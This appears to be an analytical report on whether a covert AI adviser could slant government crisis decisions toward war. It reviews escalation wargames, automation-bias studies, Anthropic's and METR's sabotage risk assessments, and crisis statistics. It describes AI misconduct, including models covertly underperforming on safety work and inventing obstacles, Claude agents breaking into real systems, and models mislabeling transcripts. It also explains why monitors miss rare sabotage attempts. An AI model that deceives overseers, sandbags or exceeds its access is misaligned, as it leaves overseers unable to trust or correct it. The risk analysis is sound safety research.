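In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found much less escalation in a differently designed game. AI players managed a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and could write their own moves and set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

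League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from a game's objectives, but they ran each version only a few times and cannot rule out other explanations. They mention Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's rival view that models learn escalation from training text full of deterrence theory.

Payne's results suggest that escalation also depends on the model. In the alliance scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

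Two studies from 2024 had already raised concerns about escalation. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. This comparison with people is valuable because Payne's study has none.

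The language of the prompt can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model advised a nuclear-armed country facing one without nuclear weapons. The researchers scripted nine rounds of escalation and let the model decide only the tenth, so that only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

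These experiments are not evidence of a hidden aim. Payne had each model play a national leader, and it misled the enemy in the game while writing out its reasoning for Payne to read. A covert AI would instead mislead the people it works for. A model can escalate in a game without having any aim outside it, and a covert AI might show restraint if it recognized a test.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

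*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested how stable such recommendations are. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In an escalation scenario, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers put different states in the same situation and added sentences to some prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

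In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE had the lowest share and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models. Almost all of these choices were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Payne's 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use, while the 2% is a share of individual choices. His games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's scoring, his more alarming briefings, or the way opponents answered each other's moves.

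The same question often produced different answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so on 42%. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. This variation would also help a covert AI, because a single slanted recommendation would look much like an ordinary one.

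Small changes to the prompt had modest effects. One version added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Of the answers for China that the researchers read closely, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

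A shift of four to eight points would be worrying if a covert AI caused it, because it would be too small to notice in any one recommendation but could matter over many crises if leaders followed the advice. The shift is also evidence that a person could slant a model's advice with a sentence or two, even if the model has no aim of its own.

The benchmark also has limits. Every prompt was in English and offered only fixed choices, so a model could not ask for more information or propose a private message to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. There was no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether experts would have threatened nuclear force more or less often. The results apply only to the versions tested, and newer models have since replaced several of those, as well as the ones in Payne's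 games.

### Whether people follow the advice

Governments are more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a leader, and bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A government may therefore be most prone to over-reliance when its staff have just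 begun to use AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged them by the shape of their wings and tail. In most trials an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

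In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Those figures understate the danger because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups also failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because the study counted participants who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, whatever their reason.

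The cadets' result is encouraging for the friction argument. If three cadets checked the same wrong label and made their mistakes independently, all three would follow it less than one time in a thousand. Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study does not prove this, and the cadets had also volunteered for it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is probably not representative of the average military.

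The experiment was also easier than reading intelligence in that participants had looked at the aircraft and made up their own minds before the AI gave its opinion. A minister who reads a summary of several hundred reports has usually not seen the reports. Marcoccia and colleagues used difficult questions, and their results were much less reassuring. The cadets' 8% is therefore probably a better guide to officers who can check a radar track for themselves than to leaders who depend on a briefing.

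Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. Their results therefore cover distortion through what a system says, but not through what it leaves out or emphasizes.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The adviser's record mattered more. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the adviser is honest, but it would also let a covert AI gain influence by performing well until a critical moment. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that people over-rely on automation more often when it has been consistently accurate.

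Distrusting a computer can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training officers to doubt their computers could therefore cause some disasters as well as prevent others.

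*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey that put people in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system advising them about a possible attack. The survey found evidence of automation bias. Few experiments come closer to a nuclear decision, but people answering a survey do not believe that millions of lives depend on them.

Wargames create more pressure and let people argue. Joshua Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, 2026) describes one he played in at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders in a standoff over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defenses and fire by itself. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group required a human to approve each shot, and kept that rule however dangerous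 the crisis became.

In the game, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. The organizers had scripted the malfunction, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' caution is more informative, but like Peter Singer's argument, it is about whether to let a machine shoot rather than whether to believe what it reports.

Another Hoover game is more worrying on that point. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program, recalls players on the brink of nuclear conflict with no clear way to calm the crisis or win. The organizers offered them a new cyberweapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and told them nobody knew how well it would work or for how long. The players ignored the uncertainty because the weapon seemed to offer a way out. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most likely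 to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

The weapon was not an AI adviser, and Schneider gives no figures for the effect. But the players had received an honest warning and disregarded it. A covert AI that wanted leaders to attack might not need to hide the risks if it could present an attack as the only way out of the crisis.

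## Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could sway government decisions

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and considers whether an AI adviser could secretly steer a government. Like defenders of the friction argument, it reasons that a misbehaving model would probably make a mistake, because it would have to get many things right while people and monitoring software watched it. But Anthropic goes further than most of them by rating each safeguard and listing the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

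### Decision sabotage

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes eight "pathways" by which the model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic itself, for example the model spoiling the company's safety research, and a seventh involves other AI developers. The eighth is "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model that shapes the information reaching important officials uses that position to push the government toward actions that increase the model's powers or serve its other interests. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the risk that remains outside AI companies. The description of this pathway doesn't mention war or crises, but it would cover a covert AI that slants briefings.

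Anthropic estimates that a model would have to misbehave often to succeed at decision sabotage, and that this would be moderately complex. The model would have to choose strategically what to show officials and their advisers, over many interactions, without making the manipulation obvious.

Anthropic then rates three things that reduce the risk. The first is lack of propensity, as Anthropic found no sign of stable hidden goals when it tested Claude. The second is restricted use, since governments adopt new technology cautiously. The third is monitoring. Anthropic sees much less of what its customers do than of what its own staff do, but it thinks a government's operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing trouble, either in the model's written reasoning or in "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations".

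Anthropic (2025) had given higher ratings four months earlier, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4.

| What reduces the risk | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of propensity | Strong | Strong |
| Restricted use | Strong | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic used almost the same words about monitoring both times, so it seems to have changed its judgment rather than its facts. It also lowered its estimate of how often the model would have to choose what to show officials, from "at nearly every applicable opportunity" in the pilot to "many interactions" by February. Anthropic still called the overall risk "very low but not negligible", but its argument about governments now depended mostly on the model's good intentions.

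The evidence about those intentions in government work is thin, consisting of "a few very lightweight assessments" within a larger automated test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide document from the same month, describes Claude Gov, the version for classified work. It was built on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had lightly retrained to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic ran only behavioral tests on Claude Gov, reasoning that the light retraining was unlikely to have changed any tendency to scheme. That reasoning is plausible, but officials handling secret intelligence were using a model that Anthropic had examined less closely than the one at the center of its report.

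Anthropic also acknowledges that a hostile state might plant a hidden behavior in a model that appears only in certain circumstances. It knows of no successful attack like this and thinks one unlikely, but realistic testing is difficult because it has a limited view of how governments use its models. In August 2026 it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misbehavior as low, partly because few actors would see a catastrophe as in their interest. This reason is weaker for a war between two other countries, which a third government might welcome.

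### When a few reports are enough

Much of this assessment depends on the estimate that a model would have to misbehave often. Anthropic reasons that a model could misbehave across many unrelated conversations only if it had consistent goals, which testing would probably have revealed. This makes sense for a model trying to influence a government's policy over months. But decisions in a crisis may depend on a handful of reports. In August 1964, one mistaken translation was enough to remove Admiral Sharp's doubts about bombing North Vietnam. A model writing such a report would have to mislead its readers only once, which might not require a consistent goal.

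Anthropic acknowledged in the pilot that its evidence, while strongly reassuring about harms that require long and reliable execution, was less so about harms "that could result from one-off actions". It also warned that Claude Opus 4 might still do clearly wrong things in rare, isolated situations. In February it again called this part of its case somewhat weaker, because it depends on which situations the testers happened to try. An international crisis is probably among the hardest situations to reproduce in a test.

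For its own safety research, Anthropic lists one pathway for a model that very often does slightly bad work and another for a model that commits a few well-chosen acts of sabotage. It rates lack of propensity as strong protection against the first but only moderate protection against the second, because it finds occasional attempts in unusual contexts plausible. Its list for governments has no separate entry for rare sabotage. If Anthropic added one and rated it consistently, the rating for lack of propensity would presumably drop to moderate, and monitoring would still be weak.

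Governments would also lack a protection that research has. Anthropic expects it could reverse most of the damage from sabotaged research if it discovered the sabotage reasonably quickly. A government that learns that a report was false after its aircraft have dropped their bombs can't undo the attack.

Still, a single act of sabotage has to be well chosen. The model would need an aim that a war would serve, a position from which its words reach the right official, and the judgment to recognize the moment and predict how the official would react. People who knew their rivals far better have failed to predict their reactions. In 1962 false reports of an American invasion made Khrushchev more willing to settle. Anthropic makes a related argument about research, finding it somewhat unlikely that the unusual situations that trigger misbehavior would also be those where sabotage could do the most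 damage.

I would not give these three requirements equal weight, because they are not equally hard to meet.

Anthropic's assessment depends on how governments organize their work, so it gives little reassurance where a model already drafts intelligence summaries. Poor judgment would make a model less effective, but a poorly chosen distortion could still do harm, even if it is about as likely to calm a crisis as to worsen it. The coincidence that Anthropic considers unlikely may also be more likely in a crisis, because extreme stakes and unfamiliar secret material make the situation unusual.

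The strongest protection is that a model would need a harmful aim, and Anthropic has found none in any Claude model. However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers, describe models that mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. This is closer to slanting a report than most known misbehavior, but it happened in simulated experiments and does not show a lasting goal.

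### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next company-wide report came out in August 2026 and covers events up to 15 July. It keeps the eight pathways and presents the argument as numbered claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Several later claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that none occurred.

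Another claim is that Anthropic would probably stop a model that misbehaved only in some situations before it did catastrophic harm. The argument has four steps:

1. The model would probably have to make several attempts.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic would probably detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would then probably act in time to prevent the harm.

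Monitors can be almost certain to catch a model that makes many attempts, yet usually miss one that makes only a few. Suppose that monitors have a 5% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others (an illustrative figure). The chance that a hundred attempts all go undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that three attempts all go undetected is about 86%.

Anthropic makes this four-step argument only for use inside the company and for harms that can be reversed. For outside use, it argues that customers use the models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do. Governments also lack its strongest model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release that model externally. These are reasons to expect fewer attempts, but they don't make anyone more likely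 to detect one. A war started by a slanted briefing would be an irreversible harm from outside use, so the four-step argument would not cover it.

Events that summer raised doubts about detection even inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had been testing their hacking skills without the usual safeguards, and a configuration error had given them access to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed old tests after a similar problem at OpenAI.

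SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that Anthropic found later. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's machine, took passwords and changed settings. Anthropic apparently did not know about the attack when it wrote its February report on that model. The model had tried to quit the task eight times and seems to have believed that the machine was part of the exercise, so the incident is poor evidence of a hidden plan. It is better evidence about monitoring, because Anthropic took months to find a break-in, which leaves clearer traces than a sentence missing from a summary.

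*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, mentions an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, another lapse that Anthropic had been slow to notice.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" but raised the rating to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. It had not concluded that its models had become more dangerous in government work. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its numbered claims still supported "very low" but chose "low" in case some of them were wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with that caution but doubts that ruling out eight listed pathways can rule out harms nobody thought to list.

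### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports and sees some material that the public does not. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave it further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025).

In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognized a test. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful, but it comes almost entirely from ordinary work, and a model that misbehaved only in a crisis could have the same record. The same month, a METR employee finished three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities.

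On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

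This matters for the government pathway because Anthropic relies there mainly on the model's lack of bad intentions, which METR thinks the report cannot confidently establish. The limits of a model's abilities are less reassuring here than for most of the other pathways. A model would struggle to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there, but models already summarize reports well. A model may still lack the political judgment to predict how a foreign or defense minister would act on a slanted summary. But this limitation could disappear as models improve, and improvement is getting harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in August, in a passage that Axios quotes, that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities.

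METR has also concentrated on AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR would need access to classified work to study a defense ministry in the same way.

### How heavily governments rely on AI

In February, Anthropic said its conclusion depended partly on the assumption that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could strongly sway that government's most consequential choices. Anthropic would reconsider if it gained credible evidence that a government using Claude relied on any language model in this way, even another company's.

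There is good evidence of wide government use. Anthropic expected major governments to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6. But even the US military's daily use of Claude could include a lot of translation, coding and routine paperwork, so it does not show that a model heavily influences decisions about war.

The false report about a Chinese ship during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is more troubling. A language model's output strongly influenced the high-stakes decision to send armed troops to board the ship, although a single analyst's mistake with the model does not prove that the US government relies heavily on AI.

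Anthropic's assumption may therefore still be true of governments in general, but it is a poor guide to a crisis. The danger in a crisis depends less on how much of a government's work passes through a model than on how many people independently check a particular report before somebody acts on it. Anthropic's main example of caution is that legislatures and other high-level bodies are slow to adopt new technology. That also offers limited comfort, because leaders who avoid AI themselves can still depend on what military and intelligence staff have written with it.

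Anthropic may also learn too late that the assumption has failed. CNN reported the ship incident in September, about two months after the period the August report covers. Another of Anthropic's conditions is that at least 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a new model's behavior wherever one of the eight pathways clearly applies. It is unclear whether a classified deployment would meet this condition, or whether outsiders could find out.

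### Whether anyone notices slightly worse work

Anthropic expects a government's operators to notice clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, but a finding from OpenAI suggests that they could miss subtler distortions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

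OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so the model was not necessarily pursuing anything harmful. But the model did worse work and kept its reasons from the people it worked for, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this.

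The small gap helps explain why such behavior is hard to catch. A model that fails 84% of the items under one description and 90% under another fails most of them either way, so a single failure is almost no evidence of the behavior. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 490 graded items under each description, and more if results within a task are correlated. Anthropic had acknowledged a similar difficulty in February, writing that it was not confident it could detect deliberate underperformance just by looking for unusually bad results in particular areas of research.

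The comparison with government work is imperfect, because doing a task badly is easier than steering a reader toward a particular decision, and an experienced analyst may spot a strange omission that an automated monitor would miss. OpenAI's staff did become suspicious, but they could watch the model work and then run matched tasks to test their suspicion, while a minister in a crisis has a single summary of the night's reports and no second version to compare it with.

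## How often severe crises occur and what a small push would add

A distortion too small to notice in any one crisis could still cause wars if there were enough crises. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a crisis, and the main databases define the term very differently.

### What counts as a crisis

The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB), a database that political scientists have maintained for decades, counts a state as in crisis when its most senior decision-makers believe they face a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, 2003). An international crisis also involves hostile exchanges serious enough to challenge the existing regional or global order.

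A false belief can meet this definition. The project lists intelligence reports among the events that can trigger a crisis, and an earlier analysis of its data found 109 cases between 1918 and 1994 in which only one side thought it was in a crisis. This makes initiating a war hard to separate from tipping a crisis into one, since a false report could create the crisis and a later report could tip it into war.

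ICB's *Version 16* contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, or almost five a year. The rate has been fairly steady. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analyzed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, just over five a year, in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*. But the crises vary enormously, and ICB's database includes both the Cuban missile crisis and the 1937 "Postage Stamp Crisis" between Nicaragua and Honduras.

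According to *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026), about a quarter of crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third involved minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17% full-scale war. Crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with mobilizations or shows of force.

ICB also includes turning points within wars already under way, and a single war can contain several crises, so the 17% is not quite the chance that a peacetime crisis ends in war.

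Another academic database, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, counts actions instead of beliefs. It covers every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It has about 300 disputes for 1993 to 2001 (33 a year), or more than 500 if one counts each pair of opponents separately.

Even researchers who accept these rules disagree about how to apply them. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, including 19 for which no source could be found. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, Gibler and Miller (2023) complain that the project counted the same clashes between Germany and Belgium twice, once as a separate dispute ending with the invasion of May 1940 and once as part of the Second World War.

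The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden requires at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year for an armed conflict and 1,000 for a war. By that standard, the Cuban missile crisis was not an armed conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. A researcher looking for chances to tip a crisis into war would miss the most famous one if they used UCDP data, and would have to sort through many minor threats if they used the Correlates of War data. ICB's definition fits this purpose best, although most of its crises are too small to threaten a major war.

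### The crises of 2025 and 2026

ICB's data stop in 2021, so Uppsala's figures are a better guide to recent years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. Puresource News lists them:

- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
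- Thailand and Cambodia
- a conflict in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden involving the United States

Of the eight conflicts, all but the war between Thailand and Cambodia involved at least one nuclear-armed state, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. That share is high, but it comes from only one year, and Israel was involved in three of the conflicts. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also notes that several dormant border disputes had turned violent.

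In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the false report about a Chinese ship could have added a crisis with China.

A covert AI could have influenced some of these conflicts more easily than others. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years, so it could not have started that war in 2025, though it might have helped widen it. India and Pakistan went from a terrorist attack to missile strikes in about two weeks and stopped fighting four days later, so a small push could much more easily have escalated or calmed that crisis.

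Nuclear crises also differ in how easily a small mistake could grow. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) sorts them by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. The worst combination is a "firestorm", where the incentive is strong and leaders have little control, so a mislabeled radar track could be disastrous. In a "stability-instability" crisis, where the incentive is weak and leaders have good control, the same error might cause a skirmish that they then contain. The other two types are the "staircase", where the incentive is strong but leaders control each step, and "brinkmanship", where the incentive is weak but leaders may lose control.

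The kind of crisis can be hard to identify, even afterward. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), Brendan Green and Austin Long agree that there are different kinds of nuclear crises but dispute how Bell and Macdonald classify them.

### Models that build nuclear war from smaller events

There has been only one nuclear war, in 1945, when a single country had the weapons, so researchers can't estimate the chance of another by counting past cases. Some instead break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains several models of this kind.

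Martin Hellman's, from 2008, concerns a crisis like the one over Cuba:

annual rate of nuclear war = λ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃.

Here λ is the number of events per year that could start such a crisis, and *P*₁ is the chance that one of them does. *P*₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and *P*₃ is the chance that this grows into full-scale nuclear war. Hellman used history to set λ at 0.06 and *P*₁ at one third. For *P*₂ and *P*₃, which have no historical record, he tried values from 10% to 50%. Multiplying all four gives an annual rate of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.5%.

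The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, entirely because of the two guesses. The historical inputs are also uncertain, because Hellman's record contained only three initiating events, one of which became a crisis on this scale. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there could have been one initiating event or five.

In the model, a covert AI could act by raising *P*₂. An increase of two percentage points would raise the annual rate by 20% if *P*₂ had been 10%, but by only 4% if it had been 50%.

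Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They multiply the rate of false alarms by the chances that an alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference, and finally causes a launch. They treat alarms during a crisis separately because officers are more likely to believe an alarm then.

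The public evidence for the first of these steps is patchy. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) relies mainly on American figures from 1977 to 1983. There is no public evidence for the last step, since no false alarm is known to have caused a launch.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route, with 14 scenarios and a list of 60 historical incidents. Their model has two branches:

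annual rate of nuclear war = (λ_T × *P*_T) + (λ_F × *P*_F).

The first branch multiplies the rate of serious threats by the chance that one provokes a deliberate first strike. The second multiplies the rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack has begun by the chance that one provokes a "retaliation" that is really the first strike. Baum and colleagues argue that high tension can increase all four terms. A general slant in intelligence could therefore be more harmful than it looks. If it raised each term by 10%, the total would rise by 21%, because each branch multiplies two terms.

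The model contains no numbers because choosing them would require knowing how close each of the 60 incidents came to war. Historians disagree sharply about this, with some seeing many near misses and others seeing none since 1945.

### A rough calculation

A simpler model is enough to examine the effect of a covert AI on war in general, conventional or nuclear. The expected number of extra wars in a decade is

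*N* × *q* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of severe crises in the decade, *q* is the chance that a covert AI is well placed to influence a given one, and *d* is how much it then raises the probability of war.

Suppose there are three severe crises a decade, a covert AI has a 20% chance of being well placed in each, and a well-placed AI raises the probability of war by two percentage points. That gives 3 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.012 extra wars a decade, or about one every 830 years. If 17% of severe crises would lead to war without the AI, there would be about half a war a decade, and the AI would increase that number by a little over 2%.

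All three inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Low | Start | High | Extra wars a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crises a decade | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.004 to 0.04 |
| Chance that a covert AI is well placed | 1% | 20% | 60% | 0.0006 to 0.036 |
| Rise in the probability of war | 0.1 points | 2 points | 10 points | 0.0006 to 0.06 |

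Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the most important input is the one we know least about, which is probably the rise in the probability of war. It has the widest range in the table and could even be negative, since an attempt to start a war might calm the crisis instead. The answer ranges from 0.00001 extra wars a decade with every input at its low value to 0.6 with every input at its high value. The calculation can show which assumptions a disagreement depends on, but it is too uncertain to settle whether the risk is acceptable.

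The 20% figure is especially doubtful because the AI needs both a harmful aim and a suitable position. If a government's AI has a 2% chance of having such an aim and a 50% chance of being in a suitable position, *q* is only 1%. A government might also use the same model in every crisis, so the aim could be present in all of them or none. The average would still be 0.0006 extra wars a decade, but it would combine a 98% chance of no added risk with a 2% chance of 0.03 extra wars a decade.

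A small number of extra wars could still matter because some wars are very large. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated that about half of wars that pass 1,000 battle deaths would become at least as devastating to the combatants as the 1990 Iraq War, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 fighters. About 2% would match the First World War. Applying that 2% to 0.012 extra wars per decade gives about a one in 4,000 chance of an extra war on that scale.

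### Whether a crisis gives way to a small push

Most crises end without a full-scale war, which suggests that a crisis can involve a good deal of error without escalating that far. Leaders usually have strong reasons not to fight, and they still have those reasons when one report is misleading.

This objection is strongest when war is unlikely to begin with. Raising the probability of war from 50% to 52% requires increasing the odds by only about 8%, and raising it from 17% to 19% requires an increase of about 15%. But raising it from 1% to 3% requires tripling the odds, which is a large push. The two-percentage-point increase used in the calculation is therefore plausible only for crises that were already dangerous.

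The 17% average does not show how many crises a small push could tip. Each crisis might have roughly a 17% chance of ending in war, so a push could matter in any of them. Or 17 in every 100 might be almost certain to end in war and the other 83 almost certain not to, so a small push would hardly ever matter. Rao's figures suggest that the truth lies somewhere between. When leaders thought their state's existence was at stake, about 69% of crises reached serious clashes or war, compared with 37% when the threat was less grave. The risk therefore varies a lot between crises, but many in even the most dangerous group stopped short of serious clashes.

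Beardsley and colleagues report some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, because neither side yet knows where the other's red lines are or how the other will read its actions. A misleading report might therefore have more effect in the first days than after each side has had time to learn about the other. But a government may already be hard to sway at that stage. In July 1914, German pressure for peace came too late partly because Vienna had committed itself early on.

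### Errors in both directions

An AI system's honest mistakes sometimes make war less likely. If they were equally likely to raise or lower the probability of war by two percentage points, they would add no wars on average, however many crises the system affected. A consistent two-point increase, by contrast, would add 0.6 expected wars over 30 crises.

Neither case is quite realistic. Honest errors could also lean one way, for example if analysts trained a system to treat a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. And a covert AI that aimed for war in every crisis might not always be able to push toward it, as Khrushchev's reaction to the invasion rumors of 1962 suggests.

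If a covert AI pushed by two points each time, in the intended direction 60% of the time and in the opposite direction 40% of the time, the average rise would be only 0.4 points. The estimate would then fall from 0.012 extra wars a decade to 0.0024, and to zero if the AI pushed in the intended direction only half the time.

Beardsley and colleagues found that adversaries were more likely to answer escalation with escalation when the stakes were low. A covert AI that could persuade a government to make a threatening move might therefore find the response harder to predict in a confrontation that endangered a state's existence, where predicting it matters most, than in a minor border dispute.

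### The cost of waiting

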